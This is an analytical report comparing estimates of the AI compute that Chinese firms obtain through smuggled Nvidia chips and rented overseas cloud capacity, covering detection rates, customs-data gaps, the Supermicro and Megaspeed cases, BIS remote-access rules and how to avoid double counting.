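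ChinaTalk's interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e is the sum of the low ends of its 2024 and 2025 ranges to the sum of the high ends. The 2025 range, 176,000 to 565,000, spans a factor of about 3, compared with 45 for 2024, although the evidence for 2025 was not that much better. Zakaria raised the 2025 lower bound in response to news that executives at the American server maker Supermicro had allegedly sold billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to China. This lifted the median from 240,000 to 312,000. The 2025 range should probably be wider, since one news story raised the median by 30%.

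Epoch AI built its own version, called the resale estimate. It keeps the range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 but widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. It also allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States banned the H20. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips during those months. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers that reporters could find, with a range of 57% to 96%, so it scales the result up by about a fifth. The median for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

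That median may be somewhat high. The Financial Times put total smuggling during the H20 ban at more than $1 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. At that pace, about 176,000 H100e would be smuggled in a full year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which combines all its evidence, is 480,000. The Financial Times figure is a minimum, so both estimates could be right, but only if its reporters found little more than a third of the trade.

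### Alleged diversions

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts by counting chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China. In April 2026, Epoch listed twelve cases from indictments and investigative reporting, excluding attempts that had clearly failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

Nearly 90% of this total comes from two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000), so its reliability depends mainly on how solid those two are. The other ten cases add up to about 30,000 H100e.

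The Supermicro case is better documented. On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected to the company, including a co-founder, over servers worth $2.5 billion (FDD, 2026). In the indictment, prosecutors stated explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. They also alleged that most of the $2.5 billion in servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did.

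A check on electricity supports the higher part of that range. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Either OBON was using a large part of the country's capacity or the servers went somewhere else.

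There is no comparable indictment for Megaspeed. The 50,000 chips are the difference between the number the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia's auditors located. A chip the auditors did not locate may be in China, in a warehouse or in a data center they did not visit, so Epoch AI lets the number diverted range from zero to 50,000.

Later evidence is mixed. Nvidia said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though it did not say how many it found there. But Grunewald reports that Nvidia had told US officials its auditors visited eight data center operators, and that two of the eight denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation of the company but announced no charges.

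### The detection rate

Some allegations are wrong, and some smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI corrects for both:

total smuggled = alleged compute × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A rough version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each assumed range. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro servers gives 106,000 H100 equivalents, counting half of the missing Megaspeed chips gives 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which reduces the sum from 191,000 to about 153,000. The estimate of all smuggled compute then depends on the share of smuggling that is detected.

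| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate between 80% and 10% in the rough version covers nearly the same range. The detection rate, which the researchers had to guess, affects the width of the estimate more than everything they learned from indictments and audits.

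The published description of the guess is also inconsistent. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the simulation used, since 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%. Using the footnote's interval would change only the low end of the total, raising it from the 190,000 in the table above to about 255,000.

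Epoch AI supports its 25% figure by citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that investigators should detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable, but the analogies are loose. Tax agencies can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they normally miss, but there is no equivalent audit of shell companies.

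There are also reasons to expect a lower rate. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that BIS, the US export control agency, had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

Delays in disclosure lower the detection rate most for recent years. According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025 and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive that June. Researchers cannot yet count any similar cases that remain undisclosed, so a detection rate for 2025 should start low and rise as cases become public.

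Even the correct detection rate would leave a lot of uncertainty, because most of the known volume comes from a few huge cases, and dividing by an average rate works well only when there are many small ones. Suppose four equally large smuggling rings exist and investigators have an independent 25% chance of exposing each one. They have a 42% chance of exposing exactly one, in which case dividing by 25% gives the right total. They have a 32% chance of exposing none, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance of exposing two or more, which gives at least double the true amount.

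The table below shows how the separate estimates compare.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, resale | through 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, diversion | through 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

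Epoch AI combines its two estimates into the 660,000 H100e it usually quotes. That figure includes 23% more chips than ChinaTalk's and 47% more compute. The difference in compute is larger because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model on the gray market, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also involved many Blackwell chips.

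### How new cases change the estimate

Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes a case over exports to China. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, adds up four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The $974 million total is too small to include all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers.

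The closest thing to an official total is in a November 2026 joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce. They reported that seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration had been charged over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The statement doesn't include the number of chips or an estimate of undetected smuggling.

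The same month, The Information reported a much larger alleged operation. Citing two people who know a Megaspeed executive, it said she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, in which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. The shipments total 240,000 H100e if every chip was an H100, or about 420,000 H100e if the mix of models was the same as in the Supermicro case. The higher figure is more than all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined.

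Putting the reported 240,000 H100e into the formula above, with the same 80% accuracy and 25% detection rate, would add 770,000 to the total and more than double it. That is almost certainly wrong, because the allowance for undetected smuggling is meant to cover cases that nobody knows about yet. When one surfaces, part of the allowance should become known volume. The detection rate therefore has to rise along with the case total, unless the new case is so large that the old total no longer looks plausible.

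The same formula exaggerates corrections in the other direction. If Nvidia has located all of Megaspeed's chips, removing the case lowers the rough estimate from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e. If all 50,000 chips went to China, the estimate rises to about 790,000. The gap between those two totals is more than three times the 111,000 H100e involved in the case. For the low end of a range, it is safer to count only well-established diversions, without scaling them up. The $510 million in servers that prosecutors explicitly traced to China would be about 29,000 H100e at the Supermicro case's average dollars per H100e, so only a small part of the total rests on firm evidence.

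### Customs records that disagree

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as an export and as an import. Smugglers have a stronger reason to falsify the export record than the import record. Malaysia, for instance, began requiring permits in 2025 for shipments of American AI chips. Buyers in China have had less reason to disguise the chips, since reselling them there is legal. Smuggling can therefore show up as imports with no matching exports.

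*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reports a $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' records of server trade for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Two seizures show how an export record can go wrong. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers displayed 72 server units with AI chips, worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, that exporters had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That October the authorities intercepted another $12.2 million of AI servers, declared as electric components, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Both shipments were bound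 for elsewhere in Asia. Had they gone through, Malaysia's statistics would have shown no server exports, even if customs officers at the destination had recorded servers. (The seized chips themselves don't belong in an estimate of smuggling, because they never arrived.)

Mismatched records can also have innocent causes, and some are easy to rule out. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but adding as much as 10% for these would only raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. When trade is growing, shipping delays tend to make recorded exports exceed recorded imports, the opposite of the mismatch here, because more goods are in transit at the end of a period than at the start.

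Routing is a more serious possibility. Customs agencies usually record imports by the country that made the goods, but exports by the destination known when the goods leave, so two countries' records can disagree even when nobody has falsified anything. For example, if a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia.

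Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce (2025) relays reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023. Supermicro's new capacity there began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Many of these machines could be legal to sell in China, either because they contain no AI chips or because they contain H20s that Nvidia sold before the ban. Nvidia sold about $18 billion of H20s. If less than a fifth of these passed through Malaysian factories and then Hong Kong, that would be enough to explain the whole gap.

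Monthly figures could help separate these explanations. Legal H20 sales stopped in April 2025, so a gap that consisted of H20 servers should have shrunk soon afterward. A gap due to smuggling should have widened, because the ban gave Chinese firms more reason to buy other chips illegally. Prices would also help, since a server with eight banned Nvidia chips costs far more than an ordinary one. An analyst should also check whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore contain the missing servers. Finding them there would not rule out smuggling, because smugglers also use the Hong Kong route.

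The gap could also arise if Malaysia and China record the same goods under different product codes. Malaysian officials might honestly classify a partly assembled server as parts, while Chinese officials classify it as a server. A smuggler's false declaration would produce the same mismatch, so finding the missing value among Malaysia's exports of components would not show that the trade was innocent. The codes are also broad. The international code for servers covers many kinds of data processing machines, and OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses it only as a proxy for AI hardware. World Trade Atlas warns that such codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

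Smuggling probably accounts for a good part of the $3.2 billion gap. The gap is much too large for freight costs to explain, the incentives favor smuggling, and Malaysian officials have caught exporters making the false declarations it would require. But the annual totals alone support only Juniewicz's claim that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

Converting the $3.2 billion gap into computing power adds uncertainty because the result depends on the assumed price. At the average price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the gap equals about 180,000 H100e. If the servers contained H100s at $25,000 per chip, the price implied by another of Epoch AI's cases, it equals 128,000. If importers declared gray-market prices of around $50,000 per chip, it equals 64,000. Some of these servers may also be in the court cases, so adding the gap to the court-case totals could count them twice.

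The gap also isn't a minimum or a maximum for all smuggling. It covers only one country, and it can miss a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia, because Chinese records should list that server as a Taiwanese product. It also misses anything that smugglers carry across the border without declaring it.

Trade flows into Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. At that rate, the two-year gap in the Chinese and Malaysian records equals less than two months of imports. Smugglers could therefore have taken $3.2 billion of servers without much effect on the overall growth in imports, and new data centers may explain most of that growth.

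### Individual shipments

Some commercial trade databases list the seller, buyer and product for each shipment. C4ADS used such data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. An earlier search by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060, one of which was listed under the name of a product that does not exist.

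This evidence is far more specific than a gap between national totals, and investigators can trace it to particular companies, but it is nearly useless for measuring volume. The $13.4 million is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap, even though it covers three transit countries and an additional year. Only careless exporters name a banned chip on the paperwork, and C4ADS itself says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

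Customs data may become more informative. In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced a database that uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips end up, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. If Chinese importers declare smuggled servers as servers, a count based on customs records will include some of them but not distinguish them from legal imports, so an analyst who adds a separate smuggling estimate could count them twice. In November 2026 BIS began to require licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. License applications would give the US government a list of declared buyers to compare with the servers it can find.

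## Reported leases and market remainders for rented cloud compute

Renting leaves little public evidence. A chip rented in a Malaysian data center never enters China, so Chinese customs does not record it, and Nvidia reports it as a sale to its buyer. Prosecutors have also had little reason to investigate, because renting was generally legal until November 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that Chinese companies could legally rent even chips located in the United States.

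Cloud companies know who their customers are but do not publish their names. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. The US government may not know the share. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas.

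A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have helped. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its beneficial owner, and to make foreign resellers do the same, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. ChinaTalk was still calling for such a rule in April 2026.

Analysts estimate how much cloud compute Chinese firms rent either by adding up the leases that reporters have found, or by starting with all the chips in the world and subtracting those that Chinese firms cannot be renting.

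### Adding up reported leases

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million, comes from adding leases. Zakaria gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes and ran a Monte Carlo simulation of roughly this form:

rented compute = sum of known clusters × multiplier for undiscovered access

The largest uncertainty among the clusters is ByteDance's use of Oracle capacity in Johor, Malaysia. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits this partnership with making Johor the world's second largest AI hub, which suggests a very large cluster but doesn't give the number of chips. The simulation also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Zakaria took their ranges from tender documents and other reports.

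Some deals have reported chip counts. Tan describes one by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech and one by Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes two by ByteDance. The table counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Customer | Location | Chips | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 | in use |
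| Tencent | Japanese provider | 15,000 | 37,500 | contract signed |
| ByteDance | Malaysia (Aolani Cloud) | 36,000 | 90,000 | planned |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | 7,000 | 17,500 | under consideration |

The four deals add up to about 151,000 H100e, or 15% of ChinaTalk's median. ByteDance had not yet received the 107,500 H100e in the last two rows. Most of the median must come from clusters whose size is less clear, such as the one in Johor, and from the multiplier.

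When nobody reports the number of chips, an analyst can try to work it out from spending:

average H100e rented = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* applied this calculation to a report that ByteDance would spend $7 billion on rented Nvidia chips in 2025. At about $1.30 an hour, the money would rent 615,000 H100s all year. But Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour in 2024, and at those prices $7 billion would rent 320,000 to 530,000. ByteDance denied the report, and Tom's Hardware doubted that so many H100s were available to rent in the Middle East and Asia.

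The calculation works better when the spending figure is reliable. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated 1.64 million H100e from reported cloud spending and 1.74 million from the electrical power of OpenAI's data centers.

To estimate compute from a single contract's value, the analyst also needs to know how long the contract runs. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, Tencent's $1.2 billion deal pays for 70,000 H100e for one year or 14,000 for five. The reported chips come to 37,500 H100e. A chip count is therefore much better evidence of compute than a contract's value.

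### Subtracting the chips that China cannot rent

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates a ceiling by subtraction, starting with Epoch AI's estimate of the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold or deployed from 2022 through 2025.

| Step | Subtracted (million H100e) | Left (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| All chips from the four companies | | 20 |
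| Sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services | 4 | 16 |
| Compute that US frontier labs use at cloud providers | 5 | 11 |
| Adjustment for the "Other" buyers | 2 | 9 |

The first subtraction depends on knowing which companies rent out chips, and the list can change. SpaceX, which owns the lab behind the Grok models, has started renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a subtraction for the end of 2026 could not simply exclude its chips.

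Later data support King's figure of 5 million H100e for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives medians for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, which add up to 4.5 million. This sum leaves out Meta and SpaceX because they mostly used their own chips, which the first subtraction had already removed. King's figure should be somewhat higher than the sum because it includes data centers that opened as late as May 2026.

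If the errors for the three labs are independent, the 4.5 million H100e total has a combined interval of roughly 3.7 to 5.7 million. That range is 2 million H100e wide, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate of what China rents. Subtracting large uncertain numbers leaves a remainder with a large error, as with Huawei's leftover memory.

The "Other" category, which covers Nvidia's customers except xAI, CoreWeave and the big cloud companies, is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI calculates it as a remainder and says it has no comprehensive breakdown of who owns those chips. The category presumably includes many of the smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, and ChinaTalk considers Chinese access to neoclouds the least understood part of the market.

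China could rent far fewer than the full 9 million H100e, because businesses and governments worldwide also rent these chips and cloud companies need many of them for their own products. Subtracting frontier labs from Google's total, for example, removes only DeepMind's share and leaves the chips used for outside cloud customers and Google's other internal work.

The ceiling also applies to a later date than the end of 2025, when many of the 20 million H100e were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational compute then. If OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, the operational total was only 12 to 17 million.

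King's floor of about 670,000 H100e comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting from cloud providers. King thinks the actual number is probably close to this floor if the reports are accurate. That estimate seems too low, since it would mean reporters had found nearly every lease in a market where neither providers nor customers have to disclose anything.

### From bounds to a distribution

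King's ceiling is more than thirteen times the floor, while the upper end of ChinaTalk's interval is three times the lower end. These widths are not directly comparable because the upper limits mean different things. ChinaTalk gives a 5% chance that the true value is above 1.8 million. King argues that the value cannot exceed 9 million, but gives no probability that it is near that figure.

Treating the bounds as a 90% interval would give poor results. A lognormal distribution with 670,000 and 9 million as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of about 2.5 million H100e, nearly four times the number King considers likely. It also assigns a 5% probability to values above 9 million, which the subtraction rules out.

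To get a distribution, an analyst has to assume what share of the rentable chips Chinese customers use:

rented compute = rentable compute × Chinese share

ChinaTalk's median is about 11% of King's 9 million, and its upper end is 20%. Neither source has direct evidence about this share. The table shows how much the assumed share matters. In the last two rows, the share follows a lognormal distribution with the given 90% interval, and the analyst discards any result below King's floor.

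| Assumption | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds treated as a lognormal 90% interval | 2.5 million | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Every value between the bounds equally likely | 4.8 million | 1.1 to 8.6 million |
| Chinese share of 5% to 25% | 1.1 million | 720,000 to 2.4 million |
| Chinese share of 3% to 50% | 1.5 million | 730,000 to 5.1 million |

Between the last two rows, the upper end more than doubles, but the lower end hardly changes because the floor determines it. Someone who thinks China rents at most about a quarter of the available chips can justify a range nearly as narrow as ChinaTalk's, but would have to explain why a larger share is so unlikely.

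The analyst also has to decide how certain the floor is. If some of the reported clusters were not yet running, the true value could be below 670,000. A simulation can allow for this by drawing the floor from a range, such as 400,000 to 670,000.

### Is a threefold range justified?

ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", but the ratio of its upper to its lower bound is more than twice as large for smuggled chips as for remote access. The narrower interval for remote access would make sense if reporters found most leases. They probably find a larger share of leases than of smuggled chips, because renting is legal and a large data center is hard to hide.

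The multiplier has to reflect how much reporters miss. If ChinaTalk's known clusters added up to about as much as King's floor, its multiplier would be around 1.5, meaning reporters had found about two thirds of the rented compute. If they had found only a quarter, which is Epoch AI's central guess for smuggling, the total would be about 2.7 million H100e.

The width of the interval also limits how uncertain the multiplier can be. For two independent lognormal quantities, the squared logarithms of their ranges add up. Suppose the upper end for the known clusters is twice the lower end. A threefold range for the total then requires:

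(ln 3)² = (ln 2)² + (ln m)²

The solution is m ≈ 2.3, so the multiplier ranges only from about 1 to 2.3. This means reporters would have found at least 43% of rented compute in nearly every scenario. If the share they found could instead be anywhere from 10% to 80%, as Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, the upper end of the total would be about nine times the lower end.

ChinaTalk published nothing that supports so narrow a range for the multiplier. Zakaria writes that Chinese access to neoclouds may greatly skew the estimate. Information about leases inside the United States is also sparse, but Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle there and that state-owned China Telecom had sought a similar deal. An upper end of around 3 million H100e would fit this evidence better than 1.8 million. The lower end has more support, because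 King's count of reported leases already exceeds it.

Electricity data could help narrow the range. In its model of Anthropic's compute, Epoch AI assumes that a typical mix of Nvidia chips provides about 945 H100e per megawatt, counting power for the computing equipment but not for cooling. At that rate, ChinaTalk's median would need about 1.1 gigawatts, and an estimate of 3 million H100e would need about 3.2 gigawatts. Adding up the power capacity of data centers with known or suspected Chinese tenants would show whether they have enough power for the higher estimate. That total would still miss Chinese customers who rent a small part of a big American data center.

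### Contracted, running and in use

A signed lease may not provide any computing power for months. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance was worth about $2.5 billion, but Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani told the Wall Street Journal it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is at most 4,000 H100s, so counting the planned 90,000 H100e as existing compute would overstate this lease's capacity more than twentyfold.

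Some running chips are idle. A total that includes idle chips in China should also include idle chips that a Chinese firm has reserved abroad, since the firm could use them at any time. For customers who rent by the hour, an analyst should count chips in proportion to the time rented. If a Chinese start-up uses 1,000 chips for six hours a day and other customers use them the rest of the time, the analyst should count 250.

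The operator's nationality does not reliably indicate who uses the chips. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and facility operators are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of their capacity will presumably serve local customers. That share should not count as Chinese compute unless the Chinese operator could take it back for its own use. Separately, chips moved from a foreign data center to China could be counted twice.

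Reporting also contradicts ChinaTalk's doubts about training large models on rented chips. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. TechSpot reports that Chinese firms favor Nvidia chips for training and increasingly run the finished models on domestic chips.

### Leases can end

A Chinese company that owns a chip in China can keep using it until it breaks. The United States can refuse to sell spare parts or newer models, but it cannot take the chip back. Access to a leased chip ends when the contract expires, or earlier if the provider or its government stops the service. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so for many leases regulation is a more immediate risk than expiry.

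BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates that risk. BIS will review license applications case by case. A data center that misses the 90-day deadline faces future export restrictions. These affect its supply of new chips, so a provider that needs no more American hardware could in principle keep its Chinese customers.

The threshold of about 760 H100s is low compared with the reported deals. Even INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells provide more than seven times that much compute. To rent 100,000 H100e without a license, a company would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected data centers. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to recommend TikTok videos, and an analyst would need to know how much of its capacity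 is used for that.

Leases inside the United States may also continue. Tan points out that a sale to an American company operating in the United States is not an export. He warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House by then, would let BIS regulate remote access to data centers in the United States and abroad.

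Chinese firms anticipated the new restrictions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on November 12 that they were trying to rent more capacity outside China, according to three people familiar with the matter. Contracted compute may therefore look unusually high at the end of 2026, even if much of it never becomes available.

The rule could improve the evidence for later estimates. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check whether their customers have Chinese owners, and BIS should learn from license applications which large data centers serve Chinese companies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that US-headquartered companies need no license for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries if they file monthly reports. But according to the Morrison Foerster summary,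 whoever ships the chips must file those reports, so they may show where the hardware went but not who rents it. These provisions also don't require BIS to publish a total.

A forecast for 2027 has to include BIS's licensing decisions. BIS will decide each application separately, but probably under one policy, so most of the large leases could continue or end together. These decisions do not change the estimate for the end of 2025, since the leased chips were available to Chinese customers then.

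## Overlaps between categories and how to count each chip once

The categories add up to China's total only if no chip is in two of them. Otherwise, the analyst has to subtract the extra counts:

total = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + rented compute − overlap

The analyst adds the categories together and subtracts the overlap, which includes the computing power of a chip in two categories once and that of a chip in three categories twice. The total then includes every chip exactly once. Subtracting the overlap between each pair of categories instead would leave out any chip in three categories, because that chip belongs to three pairs and would be added three times and subtracted three times.

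Nobody knows the overlap exactly, so it needs a range like every other part of the estimate. ChinaTalk adds its four categories without subtracting anything, which assumes no overlap. To lower its total of 2.8 million H100e by 10%, the overlap would have to be 280,000 H100e, more than all the H20s China bought.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The same chip can look both smuggled and rented if it belongs to a foreign cloud company with Chinese customers. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips through November 2025, and Nvidia's auditors located about 86,000 of them. Thairath Online traces the import figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and reports that Megaspeed rents chips to Alibaba. An analyst who counts all 136,000 as rented, and the roughly 50,000 that the auditors didn't locate as smuggled, counts those 50,000 twice and gets a total of 186,000.

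The correct number depends on where the missing chips are. The table assumes that Chinese customers can use everything running at Megaspeed's sites.

| Location of the 50,000 chips | Rented | Smuggled | Not in use | Usable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in China | 86,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 136,000 |
| All running at sites the auditors missed | 136,000 | 0 | 0 | 136,000 |
| All in warehouses | 86,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 86,000 |
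| Half in China, half in warehouses | 86,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 111,000 |

No arrangement gives a total of 186,000. If the chips are running, the usable total is the same whether they are in Shanghai or in an unlisted data center in Malaysia, and only the split between smuggled and rented changes. In each run, a simulation should therefore make one draw for the number of chips that went to China, add that number to the smuggled category, and subtract it from Megaspeed's imports before counting the rest as rented. Two separate draws could count the same chip in both categories.

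ChinaTalk's article doesn't name Megaspeed among the rented clusters, but it includes Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. Nanos, Nishball and Patel name Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, part of SemiAnalysis's reviews of cloud companies. ChinaTalk's range for Alibaba may therefore already include Megaspeed's sites. The multiplier for undiscovered access could also cover them, so adding a separate line for Megaspeed without lowering the multiplier might count the sites twice.

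ChinaTalk's total may count the missing chips twice, depending on how it sized the Alibaba projects. An estimate based on import records would include any chips that had since gone to China, and they would appear again in the smuggling total. An estimate based on electricity use would leave them out, since they no longer draw power in Malaysia. Epoch AI converts the 50,000 chips to 111,000 H100e, so the error would be at most 4% of ChinaTalk's total.

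A data center can also appear under two tenants. *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that the cloud company Zenlayer replaced Megaspeed as the tenant for 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 65,000 H100e at Epoch AI's figure of 945 H100e per megawatt. A list that combines older reports about Megaspeed with newer ones about Zenlayer would count this capacity twice.

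Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, or about 44,000 H100e, in November 2025. Since the count of 136,000 also runs through November, it may already include some or all of these chips. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia, in a count it gave US officials, left out 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. These could be the same 50,000 chips that the auditors didn't find, or the matching numbers could be a coincidence. Either way, the incomplete count doesn't show that another 50,000 chips went to China.

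Serial numbers can settle such questions. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a Shanghai firm that offered Nvidia hardware as collateral for a loan. A serial number in the November 2026 filings identified a GB300 rack, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips. The data center has ties to Megaspeed and to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but that doesn't prove that Megaspeed imported the rack. If Nvidia's records matched the serial number to a Megaspeed purchase, an analyst could move about 180 H100e from rented to smuggled. The analyst would also need to check when the rack arrived, because it may not have been in Shanghai at the end of 2025.

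Better evidence on the rest of the fleet may follow. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Malaysian officials are checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local subsidiary were re-exported (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

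### Huawei's foreign dies and memory

Huawei's chips create an overlap between finished products and their parts. Huawei designs the Ascend 910B and 910C in China, but most of these chips contain TSMC dies, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained had TSMC dies.

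The same silicon can appear in an estimate as a stockpile of dies, as an illicit import and as finished Ascend chips. Suppose Huawei uses 100,000 TSMC dies to assemble 50,000 Ascend 910Cs, of which 40,000 work. The working chips provide about 31,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). An analyst who also counts 31,000 H100e for the die stockpile and the same amount again for illicit imports gets 93,000 H100e, three times the real amount.

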